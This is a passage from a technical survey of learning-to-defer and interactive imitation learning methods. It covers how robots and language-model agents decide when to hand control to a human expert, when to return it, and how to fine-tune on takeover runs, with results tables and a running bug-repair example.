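In practice, developers have to estimate these values from data. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, did so with records of treatments. Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), takes a fixed treatment policy and decides at each step whether a clinician should choose instead. The clinician acts for one step, after which the gate decides again. SLTD defers in state $s$ at time $t$ if

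$$P\big(V_{\text{policy now}}(s,t)<V_{\text{expert now}}(s,t)-c\big)>\tau.$$

Both values assume that the same gate will control all later steps, so the choice is between deferring now and delaying deferral by one step. The probability reflects uncertainty about the *dynamics*, meaning how a patient's state responds to treatment. The method uses the records to infer a distribution over possible dynamics, separately for each time step because responses can change. It draws several samples from these distributions and, in each sample, computes both values by working backwards from the last step. If deferring is better in 14 of 20 samples, the probability is 0.7, so the gate defers when $\tau$ is 0.5.

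In an artificial test with 15 steps, every state gave a reward of 1 except a bad one that gave −5. The policy made its poor choices in earlier states, where the reward was 1. SLTD deferred in those states, while a variant based only on immediate reward did not defer until the bad state. The researchers also tested SLTD on a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 HIV patients. The values below are reported without subtracting the penalty for deferring.

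| Method | Artificial: value | Deferred | Diabetes: value | Deferred | HIV: value | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | −1.8 | 0% | 13.2 | 0% | 5.8 | 0% |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 100% | 34.2 | 100% | 14.1 | 100% |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 5.6 | 100% | 36.8 | 41% | 9.7 | 53% |
| SLTD | 8.0 | 51% | 36.9 | 40% | 14.8 | 34% |

Looking ahead mattered a great deal for HIV, where drug resistance develops over years, but made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effects of treatment appear quickly. The HIV column covers the first of two case studies, and its values must be estimates, since nobody treated patients with the combined policy. SLTD's lead over the expert on HIV is within the margin of error.

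SLTD fails when its model of the dynamics is wrong. A version that assumed constant dynamics deferred on every step in the first two tests. A version that used a single sample of the dynamics, which left out uncertainty about them, scored only 9.3 on HIV. The method would also be hard to apply to a software agent, because it needs many records of similar states and an agent's full history almost never repeats.

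### Disagreement, novelty and risk

Gates that decide when a robot should hand over usually rely on a warning sign rather than a model of the dynamics. In SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the sign is predicted disagreement with the expert. A second network uses the driving network's internal activations to predict whether the steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This threshold marked about 22 percent of the initial training frames as unsafe.

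In a racing simulator, a car trained by plain imitation drove without failures once it had this gate. It handed over control 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic. The expert was a program that took over instantly, but a human driver needs warning, so Zhang and Cho also trained a gate to predict disagreement one second ahead. The results were similar.

However, disagreement is a poor measure of danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) note in *ThriftyDAgger* that a large difference in movement may be harmless while a robot's gripper crosses empty space, but a small one may ruin a grasp. Their robot instead hands over when either novelty or risk is too high. *Novelty* is the variance among the actions of several policies trained on different samples of the demonstrations. *Risk* is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the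 task, discounted for delay. Measuring risk lets the robot ask for help in a familiar place where it often fails.

The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, through a budget. A budget of 1 percent places each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from states the robot has visited. The researchers tested the method on a simulated task in which a robot threads a ring over a peg. The table gives averages per successful training run, followed by the final policy's success rate.

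| Gate | Handovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | None | None | 24% | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48% | 55% |
| Human decides | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 100% |

LazyDAgger is a later variant of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers. ThriftyDAgger had the fewest handovers, but its budget limits only how often takeovers begin. With a budget of 1 percent, the person controlled about 42 percent of the steps. ThriftyDAgger's policy thus had more than twice as many human actions to learn from as the policy in the "human decides" row, which may explain part of its lead.

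Whether this saves the supervisor effort depends on how disruptive each switch is. Hoque and colleagues define the burden per run as $B=C\,(L+I)$, where $C$ is the number of handovers, $I$ the number of human actions in each and $L$ the time lost in switching. On the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if a switch takes more time than about eight steps. In a separate test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with either LazyDAgger or human-decided takeovers.

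### Learned and calibrated gates

Variance among policies can be low in a dangerous situation and high in a safe one. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a gate based on this variance did not request help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but did on a curve the policy could already handle. The paper's alternative, AIM, trains a network to predict whether the expert would step in. For states from past takeovers, the network is trained to output −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the policy's current action if it differs too much from the expert's. A second loss carries high scores back to the steps that lead to such states, so the gate can request help early.

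Under AIM, the system hands over to the expert when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores in states where the policy acted. A person has to watch only the first two runs. With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the final policy completed 82 percent of test drives in a simulator, close to the expert's 84 percent. Policies trained with ThriftyDAgger reached 58 percent, and those trained with a person deciding when to take over reached 61 percent. Without the second loss, AIM's result fell to 57 percent, which suggests that handing over early accounts for much of the gain.

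The comparison is probably biased in AIM's favour. The experts were neural networks, and in the initial runs they stepped in whenever their action differed from the system's by more than a threshold, which is also how AIM labels its training data. Human supervisors step in less consistently and for reasons that are harder to model. AIM also needed more help than ThriftyDAgger in the driving test, where the expert controlled 24 percent of training steps compared with 21 percent, though it needed less in a grid-world test (9 percent compared with 27 percent).

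*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses an untrained gate that compares the robot's situation and plan with a memory of successful runs. The two-armed robot plans many movements at once, and a plan can remain smooth even after the robot has dropped an object. The gate finds moments in the memory that look similar from every camera, then measures how far the planned movements are from the recorded ones. It needs both comparisons because the same view can require different movements at different stages of a task.

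The thresholds come from successful expert runs that the robot did not train on. The gate rejects a plan if its visual match is worse than 95 percent of the matches in those runs, or if its movements deviate more than in 95 percent of them. The operator takes over after two rejections in a row. Tang and Zhi fine-tuned the policy on the resulting takeovers and tested it without help on seven tasks.

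| Training data | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Plus ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Plus takeovers that the operator chose | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Plus AutoIntervene takeovers | 80.0% | 123 s |

The hardest failures for this gate to detect are those that look normal. When a robot repeatedly fails to grasp an object, each attempt resembles the start of a successful grasp. In a test of this, a simplified gate detected only 30 percent of failures. The full gate steps through a remembered successful run as the robot acts, and calls the operator if it reaches the end before the task is finished. It detected all the failures. Because the memory contains only successes, a new but valid way of doing the task could also trigger the gate, though the tests did not cover this.

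### Language-model agents on a budget

If a developer let a language model decide when to escalate, the results would be hard to predict. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models have very different implicit thresholds for escalating. The thresholds differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, instead trained a separate *helper* model to decide when to request help, within a budget for the average number of requests per task. Their agent was a small language model doing simulated household tasks, in which a person's instructions might be vague and objects might move. At each request, a better-trained model chose the next action.

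One study first trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each state. A threshold on this estimate worked well for deciding when to give up on a task, but badly for deciding when to ask for help with a single step. Help would lift the estimate just above the threshold, the weak model would take over and get stuck, and the cycle would repeat. The threshold rule did worse than asking for help at random about as often.

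Direct imitation of good requests is difficult because someone has to identify them first. A task with eight steps allows 256 patterns of asking and not asking, and each request changes the states that follow. Whether a request is worthwhile also depends on the budget, so every new budget would need new labels. Min and colleagues calculated the labels in three stages:

1. They ran the agent on training tasks with help at random steps and counted how often each state led to each other state, with and without help.
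2. They set a price $r$ per request and worked out the best decision in every recorded state. They then adjusted $r$ until the expected number of requests matched the budget.
3. They fine-tuned the helper to reproduce those decisions.

The second stage splits the value of a state into $V=S-rM$, where $S$ is the chance of success and $M$ the expected number of requests from there on. Asking is worthwhile when

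$$S_{\text{ask}}-S_{\text{don't}}>r\,(M_{\text{ask}}-M_{\text{don't}}).$$

Suppose asking raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 and the expected number of requests from 0.4 to 1.2. Ignoring any discount for later steps, the helper should ask if the penalty per request is 0.1, because the gain of 0.2 exceeds the added penalty of 0.08. It should not ask if the penalty per request is 0.3, because the added penalty is then 0.24. Changing the budget requires a new calculation and another round of fine-tuning, but no new calls to the expert.

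The results below are for the harder of two kinds of task.

| Gate | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 30.0% | 0 |
| Difficulty threshold | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Helper, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Helper, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Helper, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With the medium penalty per request, one request per task achieved most of the benefit of constant help. But there were only 40 test tasks, so the helper's lead over random requests at a similar rate amounts to six tasks. The budget is also approximate. With the low penalty, the calculation predicted 1.1 requests per task, but the helper made twice as many. Some methods have a proven limit on requests, but they rely on stronger assumptions.

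The helper, like any imitator, suffers from covariate shift. When Min and colleagues trained it only on states along the ideal runs, success at the medium penalty per request fell from 63 to 50 percent. It also made more than three requests per training task instead of fewer than one. The helper did better when trained on labels for all the recorded states, including those after badly timed requests, so perfect examples of when to ask would not have been enough.

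### A gate for an expert the agent has never met

These methods need the expert's actions, or at least the results of its help, before the gate is used. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where neither is available beforehand. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), a *novice* that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones. An expert is available only then, and the novice cannot see how the expert makes decisions.

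The benchmark's 19 environments are three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot tasks. The experts are trained policies or programs. At every step the gate determines who acts, and each expert step reduces the reward by a share $\alpha$ of the average reward per step. Danesh and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and scored each gate by the area under the resulting curve, so a gate had to do well at both low and high $\alpha$.

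One study compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to the expert. The simplest always used the expert, always used the novice, or chose between them with equal probability. Another called the expert at random with an adjustable probability. Some handed over when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold. They measured confidence by, for instance, the probability of the novice's most likely action or the difference in probability between its two most likely actions. Others measured how unusual the current situation was.

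Choosing a threshold is difficult when the expert is absent, so the researchers simulate the relationship between novice and expert on the training tasks. They train a weaker novice on fewer tasks, let the original novice play the expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair. For the shop, a developer could train a worse version of the repair agent and let the current agent stand in for the engineer. The developer would still need to estimate roughly how often the current agent will fail on new bugs, so that the weaker version can be trained to fail about as often.

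In 14 of the 19 environments, the best method used a setting chosen in this way. That figure may be optimistic, because Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they could not build a suitable weak novice. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random did surprisingly well, beating more elaborate methods in several environments. Confidence thresholds clearly outperformed the detector of unusual situations in 10.

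To find what limited performance, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time. Choosing thresholds with the real expert on the real test tasks barely helped in most environments. Replacing the simple gates with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning brought large gains in 10 of the 19. They conclude that thresholds are too simple as gates. This is plausible, but the networks had also trained on the test tasks with the expert present, which may explain part of their advantage. The best networks usually took the raw observation as input, which suggests that the novice's own confidence leaves out much of the information needed to decide when to hand over.

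### Handing control back

In the optimal-stopping formulation, the problem ends when the expert takes over. Real takeovers usually end before the task does, and a gate that never returns control wastes the expert's time. Min and colleagues found that, for a similar number of expert actions, help with selected steps worked better than help for the whole remainder of a task. The gates above return control under quite different conditions.

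| Gate | Control returns when |
|---|---|
| SLTD, Min and colleagues' helper | The expert has acted for one step; the gate then decides again |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement falls below the threshold for handing over |
| ThriftyDAgger | The two actions differ less than average, and risk is below its median |
| AIM | The two actions differ no more than average |
| AutoIntervene | The policy's plan passes stricter tests twice in a row |
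| YRC-Bench gates | The gate chooses the novice at the next step |

During a takeover, the policy can keep proposing actions in the background, and the gate can compare each proposal with what the expert does. This gives the gate direct evidence that it lacks while the policy is in control. But agreement on one easy movement doesn't show that the policy can complete the next hard one, so ThriftyDAgger also checks the risk before returning control to the policy.

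Using a single threshold for both directions can cause rapid switching, as in Min and colleagues' experiment. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means requiring stronger evidence to return control to the system than to let it keep control. ThriftyDAgger takes control from the robot when risk exceeds the 99th percentile but returns it only when risk falls below the 50th. LazyDAgger also has separate conditions for the two directions. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026) uses the same design for a robot whose general policy hands difficult stages to specialist policies and later resumes control.

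Hysteresis can also leave the expert in control for too long. Tang and Zhi tested several gates on a robot opening a box, and moved the box five centimetres in half of the runs. LazyDAgger detected 40 percent of the resulting failures but then never returned control to the policy, because the operator's recovery movements remained far from the policy's proposals. A gate based on novelty, with one threshold for switching in both directions, often returned control to the policy and immediately took it away again. AutoIntervene made every switch correctly and never interrupted a normal run, but the test covered only 20 runs of one task with one kind of disturbance, so it is limited evidence about other failures.

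Control can also return to a policy in a state it has never seen. Min and colleagues found that about 75 percent of their agent's failures at the high price involved invalid actions. They attribute this to frequent interventions leading the small model into unfamiliar states. However, their table shows only 0.4 requests per task at that price, the lowest rate of the three settings, so frequency cannot be the explanation. A single action by a stronger model might lead the small model into such a state, but the experiment does not test that.

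*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses a more cautious controller that can override a tool-using agent for one turn at a time. The controller's training labels measure the effect of one override followed by the agent's normal behaviour, so they do not cover several overrides in a row. If the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it withdraws and the agent finishes alone. This keeps the controller close to the conditions it trained on, but the repeated proposals may also mean that the agent still has the same problem.

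## Learning when the expert answers only if asked

The losses for a single decision assume a training set that contains the right answer to every case. Suppose the online shop starts its bug-sorting model without one. If the model names the faulty part of the code itself, the report goes straight to repair and the system gets no feedback on whether the model was right. If the model defers, the engineer names the part, which settles the case and also gives the system a label to compare with the answer the model would have given. The system therefore gets labels only for the cases it defers, which researchers call *selective feedback*.

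### How a system stops asking and stays wrong

Suppose the model answers "checkout" to every report that mentions a timeout, and is right 60 percent of the time. The engineer is always right, and the query cost is 0.25 errors. The model averages 0.40 errors per report, which is more than the query cost, so the system should defer all of these reports. But the system doesn't know the model's accuracy, so it uses the reports the engineer has checked to estimate it, and lets the model answer alone once the estimate reaches 75 percent.

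The model has a probability of $0.6^3$, or about 22 percent, of being right on the first three reports. If it is, the estimate is 100 percent and the system stops asking. It then gets no more labels, so the estimate stays at 100 percent while the model gets 40 percent of the reports wrong. Over 10,000 reports, the shop loses the equivalent of 1,500 errors compared with deferring. An estimate that starts too low corrects itself. If the model is right 90 percent of the time but starts badly, the system keeps deferring, and the new labels raise the estimate.

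This happens in experiments too. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. As in the example, a greedy system estimated the accuracy at each confidence level from the answers an expert had checked. They ran it 100 times on 100,000 questions in each of nine settings. In one setting, the loss compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 errors across runs. In all nine, loss was higher in runs that deferred less, with correlations between deferral and loss of −0.85 to −0.95.

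Their own method, KL-PBD, replaces the estimated accuracy with a lower confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest accuracy that the labels so far leave plausible. If all $n$ checked answers were right, the bound is

$$e^{-\varphi/n},\qquad \varphi=\log T+\log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of cases. For 10,000 reports, $\varphi$ is about 11.4. After three right answers the bound is only 2 percent, and it takes 40 right answers in a row to pass 75 percent. A model with 60 percent accuracy has roughly a one in a billion chance of starting with such a run.

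Theoretical work on this problem measures *regret*, the system's total loss minus the loss of a benchmark that already knows what the system has to learn. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, $T$, the average regret per case falls towards zero.

### Guessing only between known answers

A system can avoid the trap entirely if it answers only when the labels so far allow only one answer. Suppose each bug report is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The fault is in the checkout below some unknown boundary and in the payment queue above it. The engineer has labelled the reports at 0.2 and 0.4 "checkout" and those at 0.7 and 0.9 "payment queue". A report at 0.3 must then be a checkout fault, but one at 0.5 could be either, so the system asks the engineer.

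*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) extended this rule to any number of dimensions. For each label, the method keeps the *convex hull* of the labelled points, the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. If a new case falls inside a hull, the method answers with that hull's label. Otherwise it asks the expert. If each label's true region is convex and the expert is always right, the method never makes an error, so its regret depends only on how often it asks.

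In one dimension with $N$ labels, the expected number of queries is at most $2N\log(T+1)$. The shop, with two labels, would need on average at most about 37 queries for 10,000 reports and 55 for a million. Réveillard and colleagues also proved that no method can make the number of queries grow more slowly than logarithmically in this setting. The guarantee requires the reports to be independent draws from one distribution. If an adversary could place every new report in the middle of the gap between the known labels, the system would have to ask the expert nearly every time or accept a constant chance of error.

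The method becomes impractical for text. Language models represent a question as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the hulls fill much of the space only once the number of labels is exponential in the number of dimensions. The researchers therefore added a looser version that guesses when a case is sufficiently closer to one hull than to any other. On a set of Quora questions with 1,103 possible labels, it had the lowest regret of the four methods compared. However, they reported results for the best-performing threshold, which a new system would not know in advance, and they have no regret bound for this version. It also brings back the original problem, because a wrong guess outside the hulls produces no label to correct it.

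### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

A software agent's actions change the situations it meets later, and it may be unable to restart. Earlier theory of imitation learning, including the analysis of DAgger, assumed that the learner could restart the task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) dropped that assumption.

Their imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the expert acts, each with a prior weight. Whenever the expert acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability. On each turn, the imitator does the following:

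1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps the leading ones. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the expert with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose two hypotheses about the engineer remain.

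| | Open payment queue | Open server log | Ask the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar history: hypothesis A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Familiar history: hypothesis B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Familiar history: imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New history: hypothesis A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| New history: hypothesis B | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| New history: imitator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The imitator asks because the hypotheses disagree, not because the next action is unpredictable. If both hypotheses gave each action a probability of 0.5, the imitator would choose at random, as the engineer would, and never ask.

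As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator itself takes each action with at most the probability that the expert would. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks the expert on turn $t$. The total probability of any action, including when the expert takes it after being asked, is then at most $1+\theta_t$ times its probability with the expert in control. An action that the expert would never take therefore has probability zero.

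The main result limits the asking. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $|A|$ the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite even over an endless run, so the probability of asking tends to zero and the expected number of queries in $T$ turns grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The true hypothesis stays among the leading hypotheses throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

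These bounds are discouragingly large. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the true hypothesis survives with probability at least 90 percent, but the right-hand side of the bound is 4.8 trillion. Since $\theta_t^3$ is never more than 1, the bound allows the imitator to ask on every one of the first 4.8 trillion turns. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 raises the guaranteed probability of survival to 99 percent but makes the bound a thousand times larger. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

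Their small simulation did far better than the bound. An imitator with 531,441 hypotheses learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agent's three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly failed to match their tastes. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a choice. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the expert about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. But the hypotheses had a simple structure and included the true expert, so the test shows only that the method can be efficient when its assumptions hold.

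### When an error cannot be undone

Low average regret is not enough if one error can destroy the payment records. If a system's total number of errors grows like $\sqrt{T}$, its average regret approaches zero, but it still makes about 100 errors in 10,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the payoffs from each step, whereas other work adds them. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on step $t$, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the product for the expert, whom they call a mentor, minus the product for the agent. They want total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

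In general this is impossible, even when similar situations have similar risks. Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The other carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the rest it has to guess and is wrong about half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 80,000, although the mentor would certainly survive. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any agent whose share of queries tends to zero, there are problems like this in which catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

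The agent fails because an answer in one section gives it no information about the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. In one version, they assume that the policy belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible assignment of two actions matches some policy in the class. In the example above, this number grows with the number of sections. They also require that the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

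A simple policy class alone is not enough either. If every departure from the mentor were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which they proved is also impossible in general. Their second assumption, *local generalization*, is that using the mentor's action from a situation $x'$ in a situation $x$ changes the payoff by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

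The algorithm uses both assumptions. It keeps mistakes rare by weighting candidate policies, asking the mentor at random moments, and lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. Before taking a proposed action, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation and asks the mentor if not, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake.

The guarantees weaken quickly as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. With this algorithm, the number of queries grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lowered the exponent to $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, with regret shrinking like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table gives these powers for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

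| Dimensions | Steps with a query, 2024 | Steps with a query, 2025 | Regret factor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 0.93 |

The rates are worst-case bounds, and real situations may be easier. But for an agent that reads long texts, the bounds guarantee almost nothing within a realistic number of steps.

The follow-up also requires the agent to perform well as well as survive. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. An agent that learns by trying finds out only when it can no longer switch. Some earlier definitions of regret would still count an agent stuck in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place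 and then follows their own path. They prove that an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, even with infinitely many possible states.

### An expert with a queue

An engineer can review only one report at a time. In the model that Saketos and colleagues studied, deferred cases join a queue, and the system receives each label only after the expert has reviewed the case. Each deferral delays the labels for later ones, which the system needs in order to learn.

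The best rule still compares two costs. With $b$ cases waiting, the system should defer if the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

$$\tau_t(b)=1-\frac{M_t(b)}{c_e},$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $M_t(b)$ is the cost of the review plus all the extra waiting the deferral causes. In their experiments an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the expert finished a case in 35 percent of rounds. If the expert were instantaneous, the threshold would be 0.75. With these delays it is at most 0.69, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows.

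KL-PBD uses its lower confidence bounds in this rule. With $K$ confidence levels, its regret grows at most like $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. It grows only like $\log T$ if no level's accuracy is too close to a threshold without equaling it. Saketos and colleagues proved that these rates are close to the best possible. The table shows regret, in errors, after 50,000 medical exam questions.

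| Chance that the expert finishes a case in a round | KL-PBD | Greedy estimates | Ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 596 | 10,060 |
| 35% | 84 | 1,181 | 5,485 |
| 100% | 113 | 2,584 | 158 |

KL-PBD's caution increases regret when the confidence score is already accurate. On one set of mathematics problems, treating the score as the model's accuracy gave a regret of 232 after 100,000 questions, compared with 424 for KL-PBD. On the medical questions, where unanimous answers were right only 79 percent of the time, the same method gave a regret of 2,579, compared with 100 for KL-PBD.

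### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

So far the system has used the expert's answer unchanged, which wastes an expert whose errors are predictable. Suppose a weather service always forecasts exactly 3 degrees too high and charges a fee of 1, while the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4. Using the service's forecast unchanged gives a total loss of $9+1=10$, so the system should not ask. If the system subtracts 3 degrees from that forecast, the total loss is only the fee, so it should ask.

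The system can also stop asking too early because it underrates the expert, rather than because it overrates its own model as in the bug-sorting example. It can learn the correction only from answers it has asked for. If it has so far learned to subtract only 1 degree, asking gives a total loss of $2^2+1=5$, which still looks worse than 4. If it then stops asking, it never learns the rest of the correction.

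*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a router that separates the loss it observes from the loss it could reach with a finished correction. The correction is a polynomial in the difference between the expert's answer and the system's own prediction. The router bounds the total loss caused by unfinished corrections and adds a bonus for experts who might still prove worthwhile. If the best corrections and their expected losses follow fixed linear models, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$, up to a constant factor.

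On four test streams, three of them based on weather data, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that used answers unchanged. On one weather stream, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best alternative. Most of the gain seems to come from correcting answers rather than choosing when to request them. When Montreuil and colleagues added the same correction method to a simpler router, it did equally well on three of the four streams.

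Their system also has an advantage over the bug-sorting model because it receives the true temperature every day, whether or not it bought a forecast, and can therefore measure the expert's errors. The method corrects numbers, so it would suit an engineer who always underestimates repair times, but it offers no obvious way to correct code.

### Unreliable, unexpected and absent experts

The results rest on different assumptions about the expert and about what the system learns without one.

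| Work | What the system learns after acting alone | The expert |
|---|---|---|
| Réveillard and colleagues | Nothing | Always right, answers at once |
| Cohen and colleagues | What happened next, but not what the expert would have done | Sets the standard, answers at once |
| Plaut and colleagues | Nothing about the risk it took | Sets the standard, answers at once |
| Saketos and colleagues | Nothing | Always right, answers after a wait |
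| Montreuil and colleagues | The true outcome | May err in a predictable way, answers at once |

An expert's mistake can do lasting damage under selective feedback. In the example with reports on a line, suppose the true boundary is at 0.5 and the engineer wrongly labels a report at 0.65 "checkout". The checkout hull now runs from 0.2 to 0.65, so the system will wrongly answer "checkout" for every report between 0.5 and 0.65 and never ask about one again.

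When regret is measured against the expert's performance, an agent isn't penalized for making the same errors as the expert. An expert with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe on each step survives 1,000 steps only 37 percent of the time, and an agent that only matches that rate has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no expert is nearly always safe.

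*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows experts to err, change over time and be unavailable. The system's regret grows at most like $T^{2/3}$, but the system finds out whether its own answer was right, so it does not face selective feedback. It also explores by sometimes choosing at random among all the labels and available experts. Random choices are acceptable for sorting bug reports, but not for an action that could delete payment records.

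The assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list may be the hardest to defend, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic. If no hypothesis describes the engineer, the leading ones can all agree on an action the engineer would never take. Because they agree, the imitator would take that action without asking. Local generalization has a similar weakness. A command that clears a test database and one that clears the live database may differ by a single word, so a similarity measure based on wording would place them close together. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good representation would put them far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to detect unfamiliar situations. But detecting those situations would still require telling which small differences matter.

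Help also has to arrive before the damage is done. In the queue model, waiting adds the same penalty each round and never makes a case unsolvable, whereas the shop may go on charging customers twice until the engineer arrives. The queue also holds a limited number of cases, eight in the main experiments. When it is full, the system has to give the model's answer, however doubtful. In Plaut and colleagues' guarantees, the share of steps with a query tends to zero, but the permitted number of queries keeps growing with $T$. An agent that has needed no help for weeks can still meet an unfamiliar situation at night, and the algorithm's only instruction then is to ask.

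## Fine-tuning on runs that an expert took over

After a takeover, the developer's record of the run contains actions by both the agent and the expert. In the bug repair, the agent chose the actions on turns 1 to 12, the engineer chose them on turns 13 to 16, and the agent chose them again on turns 17 and 18. A standard SFT program would train on all eighteen turns as one demonstration, including the edits to the wrong file.

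### Targets, weights and masked turns

To train more selectively, the developer can give each turn a target action $b_t$ and a weight $w_t$:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi_\theta(b_t\mid h_t)$$

The target can be an action that nobody carried out. On turn 12 the agent edited the checkout code, but the developer could later ask the engineer for a better action and use that as the target. The history for turn 13 would still contain the agent's edit.

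A weight of zero masks a turn, just as the usual loss mask excludes tool output. If the developer masks turns 1 to 12, the agent learns to open the payment queue after twelve turns in the checkout code, but it is not trained to spend twelve turns there. Masking does not discourage the bad search either, because a masked turn adds nothing to the loss.

### DAgger's loop and its bound

DAgger obtains an expert target for every turn. For the shop, it would work like this:

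1. The engineer repairs some bugs alone, and the developer trains a first policy on those runs.
2. The policy attempts more repairs. For every history it reaches, the engineer writes down what they would have done.
3. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 several times and keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

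In step 2, the engineer can also carry out a random share of the actions, with that share falling towards zero over the rounds. This stops a weak early policy from filling the data with histories that a better policy would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best.

The training data now contain histories that the policy itself reaches. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability, on those histories, that the policy acts differently from the expert. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of runs. The expert controls the whole of the first run, the policy controls turn 1 of the second, turns 1 and 2 of the third, and so on. Each run differs from the one before it in who acts on a single turn, which adds at most $u\epsilon$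 to the expected cost on average. After $T$ such changes the policy controls the whole run, so

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon.$$

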